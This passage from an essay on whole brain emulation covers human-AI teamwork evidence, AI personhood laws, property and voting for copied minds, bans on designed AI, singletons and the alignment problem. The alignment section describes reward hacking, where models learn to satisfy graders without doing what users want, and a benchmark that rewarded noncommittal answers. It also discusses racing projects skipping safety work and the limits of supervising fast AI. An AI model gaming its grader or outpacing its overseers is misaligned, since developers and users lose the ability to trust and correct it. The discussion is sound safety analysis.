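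*Modeling the Centaur*, a conference paper on the freestyle chess tournaments of 2005 to 2008, says that teams of humans and computers outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. Their advantage looks smaller when measured move by move. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger, later program to judge 850 team performances and about as many by computers alone. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's choices, 85 were by teams, but the teams' average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

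Humans could contribute for longer in correspondence chess, because players may use computers and have days to think about each move. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a game in which the engines of the time favoured castling because it left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that castling would lead to a drawn endgame and found a winning rook move instead. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

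Edwards went on to win the 32nd world correspondence championship, but by then it had become extremely hard to beat anyone. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that he won two games, one through an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The remaining 120 or so games in the final produced a single ordinary win. Edwards blames neural-network engines, and thinks humans' main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions with a fixed structure.

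These draws don't prove that the human contribution has fallen to zero, because good play by both sides usually leads to a draw, and a small advantage may no longer show up in the results. The gap between unaided humans and machines is clearer. Friedel (2026) writes in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* that engines now play at a rating of about 3600. In reply to a reader, he cites an expert's view that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games.

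Teams of humans and chess programs kept some advantage over programs alone for perhaps two decades after Kasparov's defeat, then lost nearly all of it. Such teams may keep their advantage for more or less time in other work. Running a firm is harder to automate than chess, which has fixed rules and one clear objective, but general AI is improving much faster than chess programs were in 2000.

### Experiments on other work

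Experiments outside chess also suggest that human help makes results worse when the machine is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. Teams of humans and AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

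The second result depends strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment shows both effects with the same layout and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

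Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the human made the final decision.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The shortfall is less certain than the gain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the human checks were small.

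Two findings are more encouraging for hybrids. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation. The 2024 review found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most had neglected ways to help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Studies that gave such feedback showed somewhat better teamwork, though the evidence was tentative.

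Teams can also win by combining independent opinions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups did best because people and AI systems made different kinds of mistakes. Suppose three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is then right almost 90% of the time. But if one of the three is an AI that is right 99% of the time, the majority is right only 96% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. Human opinions could still help if the group gave them less weight.

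### How far this evidence applies to a wired-in module

A typical participant in these experiments reads an AI's advice on a screen and decides whether to take it. The results are good evidence about an emulation that uses tools through its senses. An emulation with a wired-in module would have much more time to learn the module's strengths, receive far more detailed signals, and pass on what it learned to its copies. Engineers could also test thousands of versions of the connection and keep the best. The experiments therefore probably understate what a well-integrated hybrid could do. They also leave out tasks that neither the human nor the AI can do alone, where hybrids may be most valuable.

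Closer integration could make misplaced trust worse, though. Sotala and Valpola point out that people can't tell which part of the brain a thought comes from. A lawyer can question an error in a memo she knows an AI wrote, but she might accept the same error if it felt like her own intuition. Engineers could label the module's signals or attach a measure of confidence, but she would still have to learn when to believe them.

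Integrating an emulated brain more closely with a module doesn't help if the brain has nothing to add. A team can always match its better partner by ignoring the other, so when teams in the experiments did worse than their better partner, it was because they gave the weaker one too much influence. An employer who noticed a hybrid giving its emulated brain too much influence would take the final decision away from the brain. If the module were better at every part of the job, including judging its own mistakes, the employer would have no reason to pay for the emulated brain.

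### When a human core would be kept

A core that isn't the best available worker can still last if it does something other than work.

The emulated brain may supply the hybrid's goals. An emulation that owns property can pay for modules to serve its own ends, and as the customer it can't be dismissed for being slow. Staying in charge would add little expense if the emulation had to run for only one hour per thousand hours of work. But modules that remember, plan and argue on its behalf could gradually change what it wants. Bostrom suggests a safety pact, in which a mind gives a trusted copy of its earlier self the power to reverse changes the earlier self would have rejected. This would work only while the copy could still understand the changed hybrid.

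*The emulated brain may hold legal title.* If the law allowed only human-derived minds to own companies or sign contracts, every business run by AI would need such a mind. Storing an emulation would cost about $480,000 a year at ordinary cloud prices, and running it for one subjective hour a week would add about $570,000. A large company could easily afford this. But the company would prefer an emulation that signed whatever its modules proposed, so the emulation might hold title without real control. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much of the brain an owner could replace before the mind stopped counting as human-derived.

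*People may want to keep the emulated core for its own sake.* An emulation's family may want her company, or she may want to remain herself, like the uploads in Bostrom's scenario who keep their abilities as a hobby. He thought a singleton could protect such minds by taxing outsourcing. A singer whose listeners want her in particular would also have to keep her core, though she could leave her contracts and accounts to modules.

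## What law, property and coordination could protect

The emulated core of a hybrid mind might survive because only it can hold legal title. Other human-derived minds might survive in a similar way. If they lose their work to designed AI, they will depend on their rights, wealth and votes. Others must enforce these protections, and by then the enforcers will probably rely on designed AI too.

### Legal personhood

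A *legal person* is anything that can have rights and duties in law. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) explains that under the dominant theory almost anything can be a legal person, and that corporations, ships and municipalities already are. Under a rival theory, personhood is a bundle of separate rights and liabilities, so a legislature could let an emulation own property and sue without letting it vote.

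Several US states have ruled out personhood for AI, and at least nine legislatures have introduced or passed bills that deny AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The drafters were thinking of chatbots, rivers and animals, but some of their definitions would also cover an uploaded human.

| State | Status | Wording | Would it cover an emulation? |
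|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No personhood for artificial intelligence or inanimate objects | Probably |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | No court or legislature may grant or recognise personhood in artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, animals and other listed things | Arguable |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and machines | Yes |
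| Ohio | Bill | AI includes any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and computes its outputs | Yes |

Tennessee's change covers emulations most clearly, because an emulation is a software program, whatever else it may be. The state's House approved the change by 93 votes to 2, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

Utah's law is harder to apply. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) chapter defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* but leaves "artificial intelligence" undefined. It also lists the things that can't be persons instead of limiting personhood to human beings and corporations. An emulation's lawyer could argue that the list doesn't cover her client, since nobody designed the client's intelligence and a running mind isn't inanimate. The state would reply that the law's sponsor meant to exclude everything that isn't human,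 and a court would probably agree. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, has challenged the law for interfering with the courts' powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

The most detailed text, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would bar AI from marrying, serving as a company director or owning any property. An AI's assets would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If the contract lawyer from earlier sections died in Ohio after a company had scanned her brain and started running her emulation, her savings would go to her heirs, but every fee the emulation earned would go to the company. The company would also pay for any costly mistake the emulation made.

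The bill may never pass. Trau (2026) reported in November, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, that Ohio lawmakers were unlikely to agree on any AI rules by their December deadline. But other states keep proposing similar bills. Missouri, South Carolina and Washington have bills that copy Utah's list, and a Kentucky representative announced a bill in September, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

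Gradual uploading would be especially awkward for courts. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, ask whether a patient with an AI-driven brain implant could still marry under the Ohio bill. The drafters surely didn't intend to stop her. But if a surgeon uploaded her gradually, as in Chalmers's thought experiment, she would start as a natural person and end as software, and neither Ohio's definitions nor Utah's specify when she would lose the right to own property.

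None of the laws and bills that The Regulatory Review surveyed has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to review the science, so they could still be in force when the first emulation runs, even if that is decades away. Lawmakers can repeal them, and an emulation with a fast network link could move to computers in a country with better laws within seconds. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wants a global ban on AI personhood, predicts that some countries will recognise AI agents as legal persons within five years, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*. But moving helps only an emulation that controls its own files, because an owner could just as easily move it to a country with worse laws.

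A law that treats emulations and designed AI alike is bad for emulations whether or not it lets them be persons. Without personhood, emulations own nothing. If designed AI can be persons too, emulations face competitors that are cheaper to run and can soon outnumber them in every market and election. Emulations need a law that separates the two, which in practice means testing whether a mind descends from a human brain. An auditor could compare the mind's files with an archived brain scan, but businesses would then have an incentive to attach a small piece of emulated brain to a designed system and register the whole system as human.

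### Whether an emulation would be somebody's property

A mind that isn't legally a person may be property. Caplan expects a large majority of emulations to be slaves in effect. He argues that most people wouldn't see them as human, and that biological humans would decide whose brains to copy and where the copies woke up. Slave owners usually don't know how much a worker could do, but Caplan thinks copying solves this problem. An owner could run a few dozen copies under extreme incentives, see what they achieve, and punish every later copy that falls short. Owners would also choose docile people to copy. He believes emulations wouldn't be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.

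In the comments on Caplan's post, the blogger Peter McCluskey replied that human owners couldn't supervise such fast minds. At 1,000 times human speed, a worker whose owner checks in once a day would experience nearly three years between checks, and top managers would run faster still. McCluskey expected firms under close human control to lose to firms that gave emulated managers more discretion.

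McCluskey's objection to Caplan depends on speeds that today's hardware can't reach. If an emulation ran at five times human speed, an owner who checked on it daily would be checking every five subjective days, which is normal supervision in many offices. Designed AI could also watch it continuously at whatever speed the work required. The objection is strongest in the world both of them had in mind, where emulations come first and nothing else can keep up with them.

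If designed AI comes first, slavery is less likely because nobody would pay to force work out of a full emulation when designed AI is so much cheaper. But an owner with no use for an emulation would switch it off. Ownership would be most dangerous for distilled emulations, because they might do useful work and cost $22 an hour to run.

The first human emulations may also be the hardest to defend in court, because researchers will probably build them from many donors' brains. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that creates an emulation, Emma, from the scans of thousands of volunteers. Experts think she is conscious, but the public mostly ignores the possibility because she is useful. Emma has no earlier life or property to claim, whereas a faithful copy of the contract lawyer would at least have a husband and colleagues who could testify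 that she was still herself.

Hanson warned in 1994 against treating uploads as property or taxing them especially heavily. He pointed out that slaves and other sharply separated classes have often rebelled, and thought the best way to keep the peace was to let uploads live, work, borrow and lend among everyone else. He also worried that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might make millions more and enslave them in hidden places. He therefore expected uploads to be wary of sending themselves over networks, and perhaps to prefer bodies whose skulls would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Those precautions would prevent uploads from escaping quickly to a friendlier country.

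### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

Hanson noted that "one man, one vote" would need substantial changes once voters could copy themselves. Suppose a town has 500,000 voters and a copy has to exist for only a minute to cast a ballot. At $22 an hour per copy, someone could match the number of voters for about $183,000.

The obvious fix is to give each scanned person one vote, shared among all their copies. Election officials would need a register of scans and a way to tell which copy represents the rest. Hanson expected large families of copies to find natural representatives. But as copies diverged, a tax lawyer and a ship's captain copied from the same woman might want opposite things, and each would have at most half a vote.

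A register limits how many votes emulations can gain by copying. It also protects emulations from designed AI, as long as designed AI cannot vote. But that protection depends on officials continuing to carry out voters' choices, even after the voters have stopped doing the work or paying most of the taxes.

### The arithmetic of a minority inheritance

Ownership may protect human-derived minds better than voting, because an owner doesn't have to be productive. In 1994 Hanson argued that biological humans could all gain from an upload economy if they owned a little of everything, including shares in the firms that lent to uploads. Suppose a lawyer's future wages are worth $4 million and she has $1 million invested across the whole economy. If her wages fall to nothing and total wealth grows tenfold, she goes from $5 million to $10 million. If she had only $300,000 invested, she would end up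 with $3 million and be poorer than before. Emulations in an economy run by designed AI would be in the same position, so they would want to own chips and AI companies.

Getting richer doesn't stop a group's share from shrinking. If the owners' investments grow exactly as fast as the economy, but they spend a fraction *s* of their wealth in each economic doubling, then after *n* doublings they have

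(1 − s)^n

of their original share. At 2% per doubling, they keep 82% of it after ten doublings and 13% after a hundred.

| What the owners do | Share kept after 10 doublings | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 5% of their wealth per doubling | 60% | 0.6% |
| Spend 2% | 82% | 13% |
| Spend 0.5% | 95% | 61% |
| Spend 2% of their *original* wealth per doubling and never raise it | 98% | 98% |
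| Spend 2%, start with a tenth of world wealth, and receive 0.1% of world wealth per doubling by law | 91% | 57% |
| Hold a share that the law fixes | 100% | 100% |

Owners keep nearly all of their share if they hold their spending constant, because it soon becomes a trivial fraction of a fortune that keeps doubling. If they raise their spending along with their wealth, they eventually lose most of their share. To keep spending constant, they can't make more copies of themselves, since each copy adds expenses. A legal transfer stops the decline at a floor, in this example a twentieth of world wealth, however badly the owners manage their money.

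Spending even 2% of its wealth per doubling would be frugal for an emulation. At present growth rates, a doubling takes fifteen years. Running an emulation without pause for that long would cost $7.2 billion, so it would need $360 billion to stay within 2%. An emulation with the $9.6 billion endowment from the section on costs could run forever on its 5% return, but it would spend the whole return. Its share of world wealth would therefore halve with every doubling, falling to about a thousandth of its original size after ten. A distilled emulation that cost $22 an hour to run would need about $145 million to stay within 2%.

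A hundred doublings would take 1,500 years at the economy's present growth rate and a little over eight years if it doubled monthly. Exponential growth can't last forever, though. Bostrom points out that even a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than exponential growth requires. Secure ownership also protects only what somebody already owns. Bostrom expects the most efficient minds to reach unclaimed resources in space first, so a minority could keep every asset it had and still see nearly everything new go to others. He regards this as a disaster in itself because of what the minority might have done with those resources.

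The table also assumes that nobody confiscates the owners' property. If each doubling brought a 1% chance that they would lose everything, they would have a 37% chance of still owning anything after a hundred doublings. If they did, they would have 13% of their original share, so their expected share would be about 5% of the original.

### Why people seldom rob retirees

Hanson thinks the risk of confiscation is low. In 1994 he compared it to the risk that children would refuse to repay student loans or fund Social Security, or that short people would kill all the tall people one night. Many groups could take over by force if their members coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people who did so would have to wonder whether another group, such as blond people, would be next, and they would lose close friends who are tall. He later made the same argument about retirees, who own a great deal,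 do little work and couldn't defend themselves against the young. Workers leave them alone partly because the same banks and courts protect the workers' own savings. By this reasoning, designed AIs that traded with one another under human property law would be reluctant to damage it.

Comparing emulations to retirees makes emulations look safer than they are. Workers have a personal stake in how society treats retirees, because they expect to retire one day and most have living parents. A designed AI will never become an emulation, so it has no such stake in how emulations are treated. Hanson himself said that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations. Farmers who wanted foragers' land usually took it, and the foragers who survived mostly lived where farming wasn't worthwhile.

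The argument also assumes that no one can take one group's property without making everyone else's less secure. But Utah and Idaho denied legal personhood to AI and animals while preserving it for corporations, which are also nonhuman. If lawmakers can make such precise distinctions, a future majority could exclude emulations from property law while keeping its own contracts intact.

Bostrom describes how powerful newcomers could take others' wealth gradually by influencing governments to pass laws in their favour. Both sides could try this, but he expects wealth to flow on balance towards the more productive side.

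Whether confiscating emulations' wealth is profitable depends partly on how much they own. If they own 10% of all wealth, everyone else could become 11% richer by robbing them. If they own 0.01%, the gain would be only 0.01%. If breaking the property rules cost the robbers 1% of their own wealth in lost trust, the robbery would be profitable in the first case but not the second. A small share may therefore last longer than a large one. But its size would offer little protection against a single official who could keep all the proceeds.

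In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider digital minds that would get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Someone who wants the most total wellbeing would find the split 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. An ordinary human might find it at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because the economy could become so much larger. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that both sides should therefore prefer agreeing to this split over gambling on getting everything.

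The world economy now produces roughly $110 trillion a year. After twenty doublings, 0.01% of its output would be about $11,000 trillion a year, or $1.1 million for each of 10 billion human-derived minds. That is more than five times what it would cost to run a distilled emulation continuously. After only ten doublings each mind would get $1,100, so this bargain would require either more growth first or a larger initial share. Emulations might ask for a share on either side of the bargain, since they are both human-derived and digital.

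### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that courts and governments would keep enforcing such bargains. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture spreads through human minds. Once AI can fill these roles, institutions are under less pressure to serve people. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to care what its citizens want.

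People could lose their influence over the law without any AI trying to seize power. A ministry might replace its staff with AI because it is cheaper, and a newspaper might do the same. Each change may be sensible on its own, but together they make the next one harder to resist, since citizens who have lost economic power also have less influence over the laws that might restore it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied on LessWrong that this sort of failure is unlikely if developers can cheaply make each AI do what its user intends. People could then ask their own AIs to warn them when they are losing influence and to act for them in politics and business. He worries more that a few humans will use AI to take power from the rest.

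The reply is strongest for people who own property. An emulation with a large fortune can hire excellent AI lawyers and lobbyists, and it remains a customer firms want to please. Emulations without property have no such representatives unless somebody provides them. Emulations will also most likely arrive after institutions have adjusted to designed AI, when the biological humans whose money or goodwill they relied on might be losing influence themselves.

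### Guaranteed computing and limits on copying

A government could guarantee every emulation enough hardware to run. It could not keep that promise if emulations were free to copy themselves, because, as Bostrom argues, their population could double in days or less and no economy grows that fast. Suppose a country has a billion chips and promises eight to each of its million distilled emulations. At first, this takes 0.8% of its chips. If the emulations double every day while the economy doubles every month, the country will owe them more chips than it has on the eighth day.

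The guarantee therefore needs a limit. A government could promise the eight chips to each scanned person and let all that person's copies share them. Or it could set aside a fixed percentage of all computing and divide it among whoever qualifies. Under either rule, people who copy themselves get less computing per copy. The fixed percentage is easier to provide, but it gives existing emulations a reason to oppose new ones.

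Operators of large computing centres would have to enforce these rules, and how hard that would be depends on what an emulation costs to run. A full emulation draws megawatts, so inspectors could find it from its electricity bill. A distilled emulation on eight chips draws less than 6 kilowatts and would fit in a basement. Cheaper emulations can therefore earn a living more easily, but they are much harder to protect from illegal copying.

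Hanson preferred taxes to bans, partly because a country that banned uploading or copying would only delay it until another country allowed it. Even under a world government, people might use cryptography to hide copies. Delay would also make the eventual change more sudden, since hardware would have improved in the meantime, and would give the first few uploads a larger advantage over latecomers. A tax on copies could compensate people who lost wages. Hanson admitted that, measured by wealth per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

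Limits on copying emulations protect them from competition with one another. In a world without designed AI, these limits might keep wages above the cost of running an emulation. But where designed AI sets the price of work, having fewer emulations does not raise their wages.

### How long a ban on designed AI would last

Banning designed AI would deal with the competitor directly. Governments would have to inspect chip factories and computing centres everywhere, and keep doing so for as long as emulations needed protection. If the ban has the same chance *p* of failing each year, it lasts *n* years with probability

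(1 − p)^n.

| Chance of failure per year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even a 1% yearly risk of collapse, which seems low for an agreement among rival governments, would give the ban only a 37% chance of lasting a century. The actual risk may be higher. If ten countries each had an independent 1% chance of breaking the ban every year, its chance of lasting a century would be 0.004%.

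Inspectors would also have to think as fast as the people they inspect. At 1,000 times human speed, a team of emulated engineers would have 83 subjective years between monthly visits. If political crises arose at a steady rate in subjective time, and the ban had a 1% risk of collapsing each subjective year, it would have a 0.004% chance of surviving one calendar year. A slower society of emulations could keep its agreements more easily, so its members might have good reason to accept a speed limit.

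The formula's assumption of constant risk is the easiest part to get wrong. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would make it easier to build designed AI in secret. If the risk began at 0.5% a year and doubled every twenty years, the ban would have about a 4% chance of lasting a century. If it began at 1% and halved every twenty years, that chance would be 68%, and the ban would have about a 67% chance of never failing. A ban can therefore be permanent only if enforcement improves faster than the means of evading it.

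Anyone who broke the ban by secretly running designed AI could sell its work at the price of emulated labour and profit from a 250-fold difference in costs. The ban would therefore be under most pressure where emulations most needed it. But it could survive some violations. If governments caught and reversed nine out of ten before the AI spread, a 1% yearly risk of the ban failing would fall to 0.1%, and its chance of lasting a century would rise to 90%.

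### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom argues that laws like these can't hold for long in a world of competing powers. He is concerned about what he calls *eudaemonic* agents, minds that remain conscious and enjoy things such as friendship and art for their own sake. Human-derived minds may not stay eudaemonic, and designed AI might be eudaemonic too, but his reasoning applies to any group that others outperform.

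In his view, a market wouldn't protect such a group even if many people wanted it to survive. Property rights may fail, and the group's own values may change over the ages. There is also a free-rider problem. If a million people each want human-derived minds to exist in the distant future, each can see that their own contribution makes almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

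Trying to prevent unwelcome kinds of mind from appearing would not help either. Careful checks could stop random copying errors, but people also change as they learn and combine new modules. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could upload. To exclude all unwelcome minds, a society would have to ban experiments and enhancement, and Bostrom thinks a world without such change would be undesirable.

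He therefore proposes that governments change which minds succeed, by taxing those that would otherwise take over and subsidising those they want to keep. They wouldn't need to remove every competitor, because useful designed systems could make everyone richer without displacing anyone. But a country that does this on its own gives up some growth. If it starts out equal to a rival and its economy doubles nine times while the rival's doubles ten times, it ends up half the rival's size. At the same rates, it is about a thousandth of the rival's size after a hundred of the rival's doublings. Selection then takes place between countries instead of between minds. A country that foresees this may drop its subsidies long before anyone overtakes it.

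Bostrom concludes that only a singleton avoids this, because it has no outside competitor. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton by its ability to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on each other. It might interfere very little in daily life. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one, since human societies have grown from bands to states to international organisations.

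If protecting human-derived minds costs little, the dangers of competition don't show that only a singleton could protect them. A country that spent 0.01% of its output on these minds and otherwise competed as hard as it could would fall behind very slowly. If the spending made each doubling of its economy take 0.01% longer, its economy would still be more than 99% of the size of its rival's after a hundred doublings. Bostrom's argument for a singleton is much stronger against expensive protections, such as a ban on designed AI that only some countries obey.

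Bostrom also describes how a weaker group might survive without a singleton at the start. In a war over resources, rival coalitions would bargain for allies, so the sides wouldn't divide neatly into efficient and inefficient minds. If minds could be inspected to prove that their commitments were permanent, some human-derived minds might join the winning side on terms it could never break. The winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom considers this a wasteful and risky way to reach the same result.

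The danger of a singleton is that it may govern badly. When an ordinary state ruins its economy or mistreats its people, other states can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and the rest can see that life is better elsewhere. A singleton's subjects have none of these remedies. Surveillance and control over minds might also make its rule permanent. Emulations would be especially exposed to both, because whoever controls their hardware can read, copy or edit their minds. A singleton that stopped caring about emulations could delete all of them and their backups.

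## Whether an uploaded civilization could safely build designed AI

An uploaded civilization might eventually want designed AI, either for the work it could do or as a reliable guardian. It would then face the *alignment problem*, which is how to make a designed mind pursue its makers' goals when it is more capable than they are. The civilization would face this problem in two of the three starting situations, where emulations arrive first or governments hold designed AI back. If designed AI arrives first, biological humans will have solved the problem, or failed to, before anyone runs an emulation.

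### The problem emulations would inherit

Emulations would be copies of people who haven't solved alignment. Today's developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that learns to do what its users want will score well, but so will one that learns to do whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the grader favours what users want, developers can't tell the two models apart by their scores.

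Mercor's test of professional work had a mild form of this problem. It gave credit for noncommittal answers until the company revised the scoring in September 2026. A more capable AI might satisfy its grader in ways nobody notices.

The online essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default* argues that neither those who worked publicly on the ideas behind advanced AI nor those who avoided such work have discovered how to build an aligned general AI.

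Uploaded humans who could give an AI any goal would still have to choose one. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, points out that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even the simple theory that only pleasure matters leaves many questions open, such as whether two exact copies of a happy brain state contain twice the pleasure of one. An uploaded civilization could hardly avoid that question, because its members could be copied.

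### Two dangerous transitions

Emulations wouldn't make designed AI unnecessary. Bostrom expects mature AI to make emulations obsolete except for preserving individual people. Salamon and Shulman argue in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that if human researchers can design such AI, simulated humans can do it faster. An emulation era therefore ends either in designed AI or in a lasting halt to research.

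A world that builds AI first goes through one dangerous transition, while a world that starts with emulations goes through two. If the arrival of emulations has a chance *r₁* of ending in catastrophe, and the later arrival of AI has a chance *r₂*, the total risk is

r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂.

Suppose *r₁* is 10%. Emulations then have to make the AI transition safer by enough to compensate for the risk they add:

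| Risk of building AI without emulations | Risk that emulations would have to get it below | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Impossible | – |
| 20% | 11% | 44% |
| 50% | 44% | 11% |
| 80% | 78% | 3% |

Bostrom also concludes that starting with emulations is therefore attractive mainly to people who expect biological humans to handle AI badly. He thinks emulations would probably reduce the risk of the AI transition, but finds it very unclear whether they would reduce the total risk.

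He considers three reasons to think the arrival of emulations would be less dangerous than that of AI, and doubts all of them:

- *Emulations are easier to understand.* We know a lot about what humans can and can't do, but not about how a human mind responds to enhancement. Careful engineers might design an AI that is more predictable as it changes.
- *Emulations have human motives.* This requires a very accurate emulation, and humans can be selfish and cruel. It is hard to foresee what even a kind person would do with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world.
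- *Emulations would change the world more slowly.* They use computing less efficiently, which might slow things down. But *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, suggests that emulation could progress unusually abruptly. A brain model might be nearly useless until it is almost complete, and then be able to do almost any job.

Another danger is that if scanning destroys the brain and often fails, the first volunteers will tend to be comfortable with risk, and they might then decide how cautiously to build AI. Scanning people who had their brains preserved after death would partly avoid this problem.

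Emulations could still make the AI transition safer. They would be closer to AI in speed and numbers than biological humans are, although Bostrom gives this little weight because the gap could remain wide. They would also have had to protect themselves against theft and illegal copying, so the civilization might already have secure computing centres and experienced inspectors. But a fast-growing emulation economy would have more money to spend on AI research, and its politics might still be in upheaval.

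### When extra subjective time helps

Bostrom's strongest reason for optimism is that emulations could think for a very long time before anyone caught up. If the leading project gets emulations six months before its rivals and runs them at 100,000 times human speed, the emulations have 50,000 subjective years to work on alignment. Salamon and Shulman cite the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. At 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead would give emulations 4,000 subjective years.

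The hardware priced earlier would run uploads at only about five times human speed. At that speed, Bostrom's six months would give researchers two and a half subjective years, and the four-year lead would give them twenty.

Even when uploads run at high speed, the extra time makes a project safer only if its rivals are slower. Suppose a powerful AI takes 20 years of work to build and another 10 to make safe. A careful project plans to do both, while a rival that started two years later plans to skip the safety work. If both work at the same speed, the rival will finish eight years before the careful project.

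| Who runs at 1,000 times human speed | Careful project finishes | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | After 30 years | After 22 years |
| Both projects | After 11 days | After 8 days |
| Only the careful project | After 11 days | After 22 years |

If both projects run at 1,000 times human speed, the careful one is still eight subjective years too late. It succeeds only if its rival doesn't have emulations. A project with this lead could try to make it permanent by forming a singleton, which Bostrom says would give its researchers unlimited time.

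Bostrom also describes how rivalry can eliminate safety work. In a simple model, several teams race to build AI, and safety work slows them down. If the teams are equally able, the one that does the least safety work wins, so every team ends up doing none. When ability varies more, the best team can do some safety work and still win. Emulations could make teams more equal, and so less cautious, because rival projects might employ copies of the same few outstanding researchers.

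Fast emulated researchers could work on AI's abilities as easily as on its safety. In the LessWrong discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful by default*, Byrnes expects people with enhanced intelligence to do better research on both alignment and capabilities, which would leave the overall situation much the same. Emulations would need some way to favour safety research, such as an agreement or a lead over everyone else.

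### Copies, brain data and spare hardware

A civilization of emulations could at least choose its researchers carefully. Salamon and Shulman suggest testing a person repeatedly from the same saved state, then giving copies of that person narrow, closely supervised roles. This could make a research group much more predictable than any group of biological humans, although moral objections might rule out these methods.

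Copies of the same person, however, make poor reviewers of one another's work. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of serious flaws, all three miss only 0.1%. Three copies of one reviewer could miss nearly 10%, because they have the same blind spots. A project would therefore be safer with copies of many different people, including some who distrust its leaders.

Fast emulations would also find it easier to watch an AI at work. At 1,000 times human speed, a memo that an AI writes in one minute would seem to take nearly 17 hours, so a reviewer could follow each step. But a month-long training run would feel like 83 years, so researchers could do theory quickly but would wait decades for experimental results. The advantage in supervision would disappear if the AI could use the same faster hardware.

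Emulations would have a complete working example of a mind with human values, which they could pause, alter and restart. How much they could learn from it would depend on how people made it. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research need not help AI research much, because people might copy a brain without learning its algorithms. In that case, emulations would also know less about how brains produce kindness or loyalty. If they did understand this, their rivals could use the same knowledge to build brain-like AI without human motives.

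Their hardware would be a more immediate danger. Bostrom uses the term *hardware overhang* for computing power that exists before anyone has the software to use it well. A million full emulations would occupy 20 billion chips. If somebody then wrote a designed AI that needed 16 chips per instance, those chips could run 1.25 billion instances as soon as it was installed. A million distilled emulations on eight chips each would occupy 8 million chips, enough for only 500,000 instances. An uploaded civilization that had learned to run each mind on fewer chips, and hadn't responded by making more copies, would therefore face a less sudden transition.

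### Secure computers and open research

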